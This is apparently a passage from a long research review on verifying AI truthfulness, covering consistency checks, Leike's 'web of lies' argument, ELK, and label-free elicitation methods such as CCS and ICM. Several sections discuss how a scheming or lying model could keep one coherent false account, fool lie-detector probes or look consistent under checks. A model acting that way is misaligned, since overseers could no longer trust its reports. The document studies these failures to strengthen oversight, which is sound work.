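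However, the developer would need questions with known answers to find out which of a model's two answers to trust when they disagree. The implied answer was usually better for Gemini and usually worse for Haiku. Asking again in different words may not help either. When Potash put some of the problems in three different wordings, part of the inconsistency persisted across all three for several models, including Gemini and DeepSeek.

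The first row of the table shows a more basic limit. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were more than four times as far from the truth as from its own implied answers. Some of that error comes from problems that give probabilities only in words such as "usually", which a model has to turn into numbers. But as models become more coherent, this check will produce fewer warnings, and more of the remaining errors will be ones it can't detect.

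Harder or different checks may find some of the errors that one consistency check misses. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two claims together as more likely than one of them alone. On another test, which checks whether a model's estimates keep moving in the right direction as some factor increases or decreases, the same model got the order wrong 29.2% of the time. A developer who ran only the first test would have found no inconsistency.

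Andrews and Sarkar found that the amount of incoherence a test reveals depends on how the questions are connected as well as how many there are. They asked 15 models about future stock returns, one question per conversation. In further tests on one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, they compared sets with the same number of questions and found more incoherence when the questions had closer logical links. They also ran the test on returns ten years ahead, for which nobody can score the forecasts yet. When they gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about the next day's return at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Asking questions in separate conversations is therefore a much harder test, at least for this model.

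### Why a check can lose its value in training

Andrews and Sarkar found that the more coherent of the 15 models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had found a similar pattern in older models. Some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, correlated above 0.9 with forecasting accuracy, while others provided little signal.

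Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested a forecaster that generates questions related to the original one, looks for contradictions among its answers, and adjusts the answers to reduce them. Its answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

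Fluri and colleagues saw something similar when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of large contradictions between its answers about an event and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less consistent.

Both experiments changed how a model arrived at its answers without training it, and both used models that are now old. Training might spread consistency more widely. Still, the experiments suggest why consistency goes with accuracy when nobody is aiming for consistency. A forecaster who understands a subject well will usually give consistent answers, so consistency is partly a result of understanding. Adjusting the answers directly makes them consistent without adding understanding, and a developer who then uses the same check for validation will learn very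 little. This is the main practical reason to keep at least some checks out of training, even if the developer trains on others.

### Leike's "web of lies"

The ambitious version comes from *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, in a passage on "dismantling the web of lies". Leike wanted models to tell the truth even when nobody can check their answers, and observed that many alignment methods compare things that should agree if a model is truthful:

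- its answer to a whole task, and the answer people get by giving it the parts separately and combining the results
- its behavior, and its own explanations and criticisms of that behavior
- its answers to one question asked in different ways, especially when it can't carry information from one conversation to another
- its claims, and those of copies trained from human labels with weak-to-strong methods
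- its claims, and what researchers understand about its internal workings
- its statements, and the laws of logic and probability
- its behavior, and its own interpretation of the principles that its developers gave it

Leike reasoned that a model that passes every test is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each additional check makes it harder to lie successfully, so the developer has to add checks until doing so takes more ability than the best models have.

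The argument needs four premises:

1. A truthful model would pass the checks.
2. A model that passes them all is either truthful or lying with great skill.
3. Each new check makes successful lying harder.
4. Developers can add enough checks to put successful lying out of reach of the models they have.

The argument is for combining label-free supervision with other methods, so logical checks and cross-examination would be two layers among several. The copies in the fourth comparison need human labels, and the fifth comparison needs researchers who understand the model's internals. Leike meant the argument for models moderately beyond human level, not for superintelligence.

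### How a lie spreads

The deception study shows why the third premise is plausible. Suppose a model knows that the result is unsound because the test prompts leaked into the training data. It believes that a leak is 90% likely, that the result has a 10% chance of being sound if there was a leak, and that it has a 90% chance if there wasn't. Those figures imply a probability of soundness of

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

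If the model says 0.8 and answers the other questions truthfully, the developer will see a large contradiction. To remove it, the model could also lie about the leak. If it says the probability of a leak is 10%, the implied figure is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, close to the stated 0.8. But the developer can then ask about the consequences of a leak, such as unusually good results on particular prompts, and each false answer requires others. Eventually, one of those answers may concern something that people can look up, such as whether the same prompts appear in both sets of data.

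The strongest part of Leike's argument is that consistency connects claims nobody can check to facts people can check, so a few verified facts can constrain many unverified claims. Without such facts, consistency checks show only that the claims agree with each other.

But a false story can be consistent with the verified facts. A model could admit the leak but claim that it hardly matters, giving the result an 80% chance of being sound even with a leak. The implied probability that the result is sound is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is consistent with the original lie. The disagreement is now about how much a leak matters, which inspecting files can't settle. Human specialists sincerely hold mistaken opinions of this kind. Alignment research depends heavily on such judgments, so checks may constrain the answers to its most important questions least.

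The Alignment Research Center reached a related conclusion about eliciting latent knowledge. Consistency requirements can make it much harder for a dishonest reporter to invent answers to questions on which people are uncertain, but observations don't settle every question. The extreme case is a question about the dark side of the moon, which has no connection to anything else the developer asks. The problem also arises naturally whenever people think someone may have tampered with the sensors, because the available observations then fit both accounts with tampering and accounts without it.

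### Honest failures and coherent stories

The first premise is false for current models if "truthful" means only that a model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when a request mentioned that its writer had drunk coffee that morning. Carelessness explains this much better than lying does. Developers therefore have to tolerate some contradictions, which means a lying model can also contradict itself sometimes without being caught.

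A calculation shows how this changes Leike's argument. Suppose a liar has a 5% chance of failing each check, independently of the others. Its chance of passing 100 checks is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But an honest model with a 1% chance of a careless error on each check would pass all 100 only about 37% of the time. The developer could compare the number of failures instead of requiring a perfect record. The liar would average five failures and the honest model one. With enough checks, even small differences in failure rate would show up.

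The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If a model derives every answer from one coherent false account of the deception study, its answers will agree with each other, as true answers do, because they share a coherent source. A thousand questions then provide little more evidence than the first few. Adding checks helps most against a model that invents each lie separately.

Such a model would still need to keep two pictures of the world, one for its own use and one for its answers. Fluri and colleagues say that using consistency tests to detect lies assumes that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. The need to maintain a second picture is a reason to think this assumption is often correct, and researchers might also find traces of that picture inside the model. However, current methods of looking for such traces can fail on coherent false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing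 LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three language models answer as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes meant to detect lies from a model's internal states. Many failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. A simple new probe did better, so the failures may be due to the existing probes rather than a fundamental limit.

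A human simulator is a more serious problem for the second premise. Its answers aren't truthful, but they are consistent because they come from its model of human reasoning, so it needs no extra computation to maintain a lie.

Christiano and colleagues had considered this case two years before Leike's essay. They proposed penalizing a reporter during training for inconsistent answers across many inputs. A basic human simulator processes each input separately and gives whatever answer looks most convincing. It might report tampering where it is obvious but not in an almost identical situation where it is hidden, and people could notice the difference. If developers chose the inputs at random, a bad reporter might have to process an enormous number of other situations before each answer to stay consistent. Answering honestly could then take the least computation, which is the outcome Leike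 wanted.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for a counterexample and found a plausible one, in which a bad reporter aims to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. They suspect that some way of doing this always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth on their own. People usually also rely on other assumptions to choose between consistent stories, such as that simple explanations which have worked before will probably work again.

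As an AI system's model of the world becomes more complicated, translating it into human terms gets harder. Looking consistent need not get harder, because its difficulty depends mostly on how people reason and what they can check. For a sufficiently advanced system, looking consistent could therefore be easier than telling the truth, which would undermine Leike's fourth premise. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument as far from watertight, and think that some consistency check may well give honest translation a large advantage. But nobody has shown that such a check exists, and simply adding more checks is not a way to find one.

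### Scheming as a crux

The value of a check also depends on why a model gives wrong answers. Training may have failed to draw out what the model knows, which researchers call under-elicitation, or the model may be scheming. In November 2024, Leike argued in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* that both are important to address.

If the problem is under-elicitation, the model should behave the same way in a test as in real use, so the accuracy of its consistent answers on old studies is at least a rough guide to their accuracy on new ones.

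A scheming model might answer honestly about the old studies because it expects people to know the outcomes, so a good record on them would be poor evidence that its verdict on the deception study is honest. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that recent models are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. That is a reason not to assume that a scheming model would contradict itself, though it doesn't mean that these models are scheming.

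Leike's "leap of faith" refers to the same difficulty. Developers can collect evidence from other settings and run extremely expensive evaluations of a few cases, but they can't confirm that a model generalizes well on tasks that nobody can judge. Leike also noted that nobody had studied how well a reward model trained with weak-to-strong methods would hold up when a second model optimized against it.

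Using consistency only as a check is less risky than training on it. A fault in a training signal can shape everything the model learns, while the same fault in a test leaves the model unchanged and gives the developer one misleading result. But a developer who trusts the model's verdict on the deception study because the model passed the check is still relying on consistency as evidence that the verdict is correct.

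### Separate standards for the two cases

Ansh recommends judging every oversight method twice, once assuming the most capable models aren't scheming and once assuming they are.

Under the first assumption, researchers hide the correct answers in some field, let developers use any combination of methods, and measure how well the model performs. The weak-to-strong experiments use essentially this approach, and consistency checks can do well when tested this way. In Potash's results, for example, inconsistent responses were less accurate when compared with the hidden answers.

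The second standard is adversarial. One team proposes an oversight method and must show that it still works on versions of the model that another team has built to undermine it. Ansh thinks this standard is probably too strict for many weak-to-strong methods. To test a method that reads a model's internals, for example, the attacking team must be free to reshape those internals, which real scheming models probably couldn't do to the same extent. The standard also assumes that researchers won't learn much about how training shapes generalization, which is what weak-to-strong research is meant to teach them. Even allowing for these problems with the standard, Ansh does not see how to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on scheming models, but does not consider this a fatal problem.

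A reply to Ansh's post goes further. Its writer expects that no weak-to-strong method can do well by the adversarial standard but that some scalable oversight methods will, and so considers scalable oversight a more reliable response to models that subvert oversight whenever they think people can't evaluate the result. One reason to agree is that weak-to-strong generalization depends on how the model chooses to behave where supervision is weak. A strengthened overseer can judge more of the work directly, which leaves fewer such places. This advantage lasts only while the overseer keeps up with the model, and there is still limited evidence that debate and similar methods achieve this.

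Neither Ansh nor the reply discusses consistency checks separately, but a check on answers alone would probably fail the adversarial standard, because the attacking team could train a model to give one coherent false account. Contradictions would still be useful. Specialists who can't judge the deception study can see when two of a model's statements about it conflict, and so can the judge of a debate. Developers could therefore use consistency checks as one of the tools that strengthen an overseer. If they think the model may be scheming, they should investigate every serious contradiction but give very little weight to the absence of one.

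## Can training without labels match human supervision?

CCS fell well short of training with correct labels. To serve as a main training method, a label-free method has to do much better, at least on tasks where people can check the results. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues published in June 2025, came much closer. On several standard tasks, models trained on their own labels were about as accurate as models trained on correct ones. Burns and Leike both worked on the project.

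### What ICM looks for

ICM takes a set of unlabeled statements and searches for labels that fit together. It works on a pretrained model that has not yet been trained as an assistant, and uses the model's text predictions instead of its activations. Each item is a claim followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and the model predicts whether "True" or "False" comes next.

A set of labels gets a score with two parts. The first is mutual predictability. Hide one label, show the model all the other statements with their labels, and record the probability it gives the hidden label. Then do the same for every statement and add up the logarithms:

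P(D) = Σ log P(label of statement i | statement i and all the other labeled statements)

This sum is highest when the labels seem to follow one rule that the model recognizes. The second part, logical consistency, is a count of contradictions, I(D). The full objective is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability and usually starts at 50.

Four short statements show why predictability isn't enough. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula:

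| Labeling | "17 is larger than 12" | "12 is larger than 17" | "45 is larger than 30" | "30 is larger than 45" | Probability of each hidden label | P(D) | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | False | True | False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| All the same | True | True | True | True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |
| Reversed | False | True | False | True | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 |
| No pattern | True | False | False | True | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 |

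A model that sees three statements labeled "True" can guess that the fourth is also "True" without comparing any numbers. The second row therefore scores higher than the correct one on predictability alone, but it is logically impossible because 17 and 12 can't each be larger than the other.

The penalty for contradictions may still be too small. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so the second row loses 4 points. With α at 50, that row still scores higher than the correct labeling, at −14.3 versus −21.1. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

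The third row is the reversal that CCS cannot detect. ICM has some protection against it because the model has already learned what "True" and "False" mean, so it should assign a slightly lower probability to "False" after a true statement. In one test, the search started from labels that were all wrong, and final accuracy dropped only moderately.

Some of the logical rules are weak. For mathematics problems, the rule is that two different answers to one problem can't both be true, and labeling every answer "False" satisfies it.

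### The search

Even for a thousand statements, there are far too many possible labelings to score them all. ICM builds one up gradually:

1. **Start.** Pick a few statements, typically eight, and label them at random. Repair any contradictions.
2. **Choose a statement.** It can be new or already labeled, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. New statements with a logical link to labeled ones are much more likely to come up.
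3. **Label it.** Use whichever label the model finds more likely, given all the other labels.
4. **Repair contradictions.** For each contradictory pair, try the combinations that logic allows and keep the one with the highest score.
5. **Accept or reject.** If the score has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).
6. **Repeat**, lowering the temperature T as the search goes on.

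The fifth step comes from simulated annealing, a standard technique for searches that could otherwise get stuck. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at a temperature of 10 and a 0.7% chance at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature over time therefore lets the search explore early on and makes it stricter later.

The search starts with a few random labels as a compromise. Without any initial labels, the model didn't understand the task and did little better than chance, but the search usually got stuck when every example started with a random label. When the search ends, the developer can put the final labels in a prompt as examples or fine-tune the model on them.

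### Results on standard tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others. The tasks were to judge whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems are correct (GSM8K verification), whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are true (TruthfulQA), and which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca).

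| Task | CCS | ICM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% with crowdworkers' labels |
| Author's gender | – | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

Without examples or training, the same models scored about 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA. ICM therefore closed about 96% of the gap on both tasks. The researchers suspected a mistake at first, so they reran the method on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code on a different model.

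Despite these precautions, some label information still leaked into the TruthfulQA result. Shrivastava and colleagues, who later tested simpler methods, point out that the logical rule for TruthfulQA groups the answers to each question by whether they are actually true. For example, one question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule requires them to have the same label. A model that confidently labels London as false will then label the other three correctly, even if it has no information about them. The 90.9% is therefore not a purely label-free result, which is unfortunate because TruthfulQA is the only task here built around common misconceptions.

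In the Alpaca test, the "correct" answer is the majority view of four people, while each training label came from one person. ICM did better than single annotators at predicting what a small group would prefer, which is useful but doesn't show that the model is better than people at judging helpfulness.

ICM did no better than chance on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. ICM failed because a model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. They conclude that the method can elicit only concepts already salient to the model. The basic version also can't handle long inputs, since many labeled examples have to fit into one prompt.

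### What guessing an author's gender can show

The task in the last row of the table is the paper's closest test of superhuman supervision. The model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and predicts which the man wrote. Five freelance annotators, all native speakers, were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs. ICM reached about 80%. The sampling error on the human test figure is around five points, so the difference is too large for sampling error to explain.

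This shows that label-free training can produce a model more accurate than the people who would otherwise have labeled the data. It is also mild evidence that the model had not become a human simulator, because a model that reproduced the annotators' guesses would have scored about 60%.

But the task differs from the deception study in ways that make it easier. The bloggers knew their own gender and had reported it. The model's pretraining text presumably contained many posts by people whose gender was clear from the text and few records of strangers guessing the gender of anonymous bloggers, so the truth was better represented than human opinion about it. For a disputed piece of research, the pretraining text is full of specialists' opinions and may contain nothing that settles who is right.

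The model also had less hidden ability to bring out than the table suggests. Shrivastava's group got about 75% just by asking the model with a slightly different prompt, compared with about 78% for a prompt full of correctly labeled examples, so most of the superhuman ability was available without ICM.

### Training an assistant

Developers care more about assistants than about true-or-false questions, so Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on ICM's labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another assistant the same way with human labels. The first version of the paper and the current one report different experiments, and the blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes the experiment from the first version.

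| | First version and blog post | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Assistant built on | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Judge of the two assistants | Reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model for Claude 4 Opus |
| Label-free reward model against the human-supervised one | 75.0% to 72.2% on RewardBench | Lower on average with 5,000 examples each |
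| Label-free assistant against the human-supervised one | Won 60% of comparisons | About equal on average, better on chat and safety, worse on mathematics and coding |

The label-free assistant reportedly beat its human-supervised counterpart in the Haiku experiment and roughly matched it in the Sonnet experiment. Neither Haiku assistant was close to a finished product. The public Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained for much longer on far more data, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

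The current version also compares reward models built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 unlabeled examples, ICM's average score on RewardBench rose from 0.69 with Haiku to 0.79 with Sonnet. Reward models trained on 5,000 human labels improved more, scoring slightly below ICM with Haiku but above it with Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but Sonnet trained on human labels reached 0.66.

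That result is some evidence against the main-method view, which predicts that label-free training will gain on human labels as models improve. It comes from only two models, and Wen and colleagues have a reasonable explanation, which is that good labels can teach a model something new, while elicitation can only draw out what the model can already do. They still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the task. It already does so where good labels are scarce, as when Sonnet with 5,000 unlabeled examples beat Sonnet with 512 human labels by 6%.

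The label-free runs also involved people, since somebody wrote the instruction to judge which output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The blog post says the method gives developers limited control over the model's behavior, so they still need to supply something like a task description or a constitution. The paper adds that people would have to check whether the model interprets the constitution as intended, perhaps with scalable oversight.

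### How much simpler methods achieve

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took ICM apart in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They listed five ingredients that might explain its success:

- examples in the prompt, even with random labels, which show the model what kind of task it is facing
- bootstrapping, which means using the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next
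- bootstrapping from only the most confident predictions
- making the labels logically consistent
- searching directly for mutual predictability

They then built simple methods from the first four and ran them on the same datasets with similar settings. They measured how much of the benefit of correct labels each method recovered, both when the labels went into a prompt and when the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own predictions.

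| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts containing random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The first row affects how to read ICM's results, because random labels contain no information about which answers are right. They can help only by showing the model what it is supposed to do. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within a point of its score when prompted with correct labels. Much of the gap that ICM closed was therefore due to the model not understanding what it was being asked. Closing that part of the gap is worthwhile, but it has little to do with knowledge that people lack.

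Random labels did not always work as well as correct ones. On GSM8K, the model reached about 61% accuracy with random labels and about 68% with correct labels. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed most of that gap.

Only ICM searches directly for mutual predictability. Consistent bootstrapping, which lacks this search, left at most 17% of the gap open with prompting and 9% with fine-tuning, so the search had little room to add anything on these datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because bootstrapping probably raises mutual predictability indirectly and the original ICM prompts ended in a stray space that may have lowered their scores. The version of ICM used for the Sonnet assistant was already simpler. To handle long inputs, it repeatedly trains on most of the labels, relabels the rest and makes each group agree with its most confident member, with no step that accepts or rejects changes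 according to the score.

Coherent labels still seem to be valuable. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate sets whose errors were random, and ICM's always worked better. They guess that ICM's errors follow the model's own understanding of the task, while random errors obscure it. Labels from bootstrapping would presumably share this advantage.

Shrivastava and colleagues also could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, although the original researchers confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Without correct labels to check against, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and the search should stop.

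The other problem is the amount of computation required. Wen and colleagues report two to four search steps per example, but each step predicts every existing label again, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

When the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly ten percentage points. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. This may be the most important result for alignment. The likely reason for the gap is the one Wen and colleagues give for Sonnet: with enough correct labels, training teaches the model new skills as well as eliciting existing ones. Nobody tested ICM itself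 at this size. Label-free training has so far matched only a fairly small amount of human supervision.

### Where the signal comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that a model can improve without outside feedback because it already learned the information it needs from its pretraining text. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to them, taking the answers one after another. ICM uses a similar measure but predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

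The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set of answers that are each most likely on their own. In an example adapted from theirs, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide evenly among four combinations of other sauces, two of which have mustard on the burger. Mustard is then more popular on burgers than mayonnaise, by 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others, so a search for coherence picks mayonnaise. ICM's verdicts on a large set of studies might likewise follow whichever school of thought appears most often as a complete package in the training text.

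Qiu and colleagues prove a limit on how far accuracy on labeled examples can differ from accuracy overall. With probability 1 − δ,

difference ≤ √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the answers, which is small when they are coherent, and N is the number of labeled examples. With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the limit is 32 percentage points for answers that take 100 bits and 15 points for answers that take 20. Coherence therefore makes success on the labeled examples a better guide to the rest.

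The formula gives no guarantee when there are no labels. The main theorem covers learning from a mixture of labeled and unlabeled examples, and its extension to purely label-free training is a conjecture. Under the theory, success also depends on how well the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the correct answers. A good approximation is plausible for arithmetic and common misconceptions, but in doubt for research that nobody has judged correctly. The theory therefore explains ICM's results fairly well, but it supports combining coherence with labels more directly than using coherence alone.

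### Moral judgments

Label-free training seems well suited to values, because people disagree about them and labels carry the biases of whoever supplies them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million everyday judgments from crowdworkers, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models. For three of them, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. The comparison is confounded because the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on ICM's labels but finished chat models on the human ones.

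Results varied more on ETHICS, a set of short scenarios. A Mistral model's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two events is more pleasant. In a further experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues trained a moral reward model on 4,000 ICM labels. It scored 71.3% to 75.4%, close to its human-supervised counterpart. They left this experiment out of the conference version.

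These percentages measure agreement with people. Norm Bank is presented as a record of what its participants thought, with no claim that they were right. ETHICS used annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and discarded scenarios on which too many of them disagreed. A model that scores 96% has learned to predict English speakers' judgments on cases selected because annotators largely agreed about them.

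A third test shows how easily facts and values get mixed up. It combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people and counts a failure whenever the model does not affirm the right. The failure rate was 11.97% for the pretrained models, 9.85% for the chat models and 4.1% with ICM. But some statements say that a group is equal before the law, and the groups include people from North Korea, so "False" might be an accurate answer. All the models did much better when the statements said that people *should* have the right, which suggests that at least some of the measured bias came from models answering about the rights people have in practice.

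*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) avoids part of the difficulty by asking what particular groups believe. For each of 13 countries, ICM inferred answers to survey questions, and a model used them as examples to predict the country's most common answer to other questions. The model's accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the real survey. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. With examples that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, the model scored about eight points lower for both countries and political groups.

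Nigeria was one of three countries where ICM did worst. Mahbub and colleagues reran it with real answers to four of the questions on which it was least certain, and accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70%. Real answers to four randomly chosen questions raised accuracy only to 42%. Coherence fell as accuracy rose, so the model's most coherent picture of Nigerian opinion had been badly wrong. They note that internet text represents some populations poorly.

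Matching labels therefore means different things in these experiments. Whether a study is sound doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so a human simulator that repeats the specialists' mistakes has failed. When the task is to predict what Nigerians told a survey, the developer wants a human simulator, because the correct answers are people's opinions. A model can also score well on Norm Bank and ETHICS by simulating people, although the questions seem to be about right and wrong. Good results on these two datasets cannot show that ICM would avoid human error on facts.

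There is a separate, older dispute about whether coherence deserves more authority in ethics than in science. In John Rawls's process of reflective equilibrium, people revise their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two fit together. On that view, the fit is part of what justifies a moral position, whereas consistent verdicts on the deception study are only evidence about a fact. Mahbub and colleagues appeal to this idea. But more than one moral outlook can be coherent, and ICM selects the one that a model can best predict from text. In Rawls's process, people do the revising, and they can reject a coherent result they find unacceptable.

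### What this means for the main-method view

After CCS, it was unclear whether label-free training works well even where people can check the answers. ICM and the simpler methods are good evidence that it does when the concepts are familiar from human writing and the training set has a few thousand examples. A developer who wants a model to apply an ordinary idea of correctness or helpfulness probably needs far fewer labels than was typical before 2025.

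Burns expected this success to carry over to questions people can't check, but researchers have hardly tested whether it does. The model clearly outdid the people who would have labeled the data on only one task here, guessing a blogger's gender, and simple prompting was almost as accurate. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their methods to bring out superhuman knowledge, because a mistaken human belief can also be consistent and salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets may make such methods look better than they are.

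A more informative test would use questions that specialists were confidently wrong about when the model's pretraining data ended, but that later evidence has settled. One source would be studies whose flaws were discovered only after that date. On these questions, the answer specialists would have given differs from the true one, so researchers could see which of the two a label-free method finds.

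## Do label-free methods find the truth or the most prominent feature?

A label-free method could fail such a test by finding a salient feature other than truth. A salient feature is a property of the data that stands out in a model's internal representation and may be mistaken for truth. Suppose a developer runs CCS on a large collection of alignment studies, and the most salient feature is whether a study has a large sample. The probe might sort the studies by sample size, and its outputs could still be confident and perfectly consistent. It could even look accurate on old studies if the ones with large samples were usually sound.

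Experiments published in 2023 and 2026 show that this kind of mistake is common. They are the strongest empirical argument for giving label-free methods only a small role.

### Any yes-or-no feature fits the CCS loss

Burns had argued that few features other than truth are logically consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss does not distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature. Rohin Shah, a co-author, was later first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, which raises a similar objection to CCS.

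The proof takes a few lines. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, such as whether the study in question has a large sample. Build a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability of h and the "No" text a probability of 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are then

consistency term = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

confidence term = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe's final answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. Its answer to every question about soundness therefore depends only on the sample size, and no probe can have a lower loss.

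A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both probabilities on each question with one minus their value leaves the consistency term unchanged. For example, if 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, and the consistency term is 0.01 either way. The original confidence term does change, but only because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues removed this asymmetry. With their version, a developer could reverse any selection of a probe's verdicts without changing the total loss. CCS was already known to miss a reversal of all the verdicts, which is one case of this result.

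These theorems show that bad probes exist, not that CCS will find them. A linear probe can sort studies by size only if some direction in the activations tracks size, and training must then settle on that direction rather than another with an equally low loss. If truth were the most prominent candidate, CCS could still work well in practice, though not because of the consistency loss.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

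Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds by adding distractions to ordinary classification tasks. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which divides the data into clusters. They used three models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting points.

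In the first experiment, the probes were meant to separate positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA, k-means and a substantial number of the CCS probes had sorted the prompts by their last word, and some of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The activations still contained information about the reviews, but the last word was more prominent.

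Real data rarely contain anything so artificial, so the next experiment added an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model further trained to follow instructions was less affected, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before its probes predicted it.

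This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. The probe may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt, which would not require the model to represent what Alice believes.

Another experiment made this explanation less likely by leaving the model to infer Alice's opinion. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate, and the instruction-trained model showed no such effect. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the worry about simulated characters, but its results are also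 the least uniform.

The researchers' last test used TruthfulQA, with no planted feature. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, although the instruction added no facts. The differences in the other models were less systematic. TruthfulQA has correct answers, so a developer can check which wording works best. Without correct answers, the developer would have to guess, and the choice of wording could change which answers the probes classify as true.

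CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Since PCA doesn't use consistency, this supports the suspicion that CCS's results come mostly from the contrast pairs. A probe trained on correct labels did well throughout, so the right answers were available in the activations.

### How many rival features are there?

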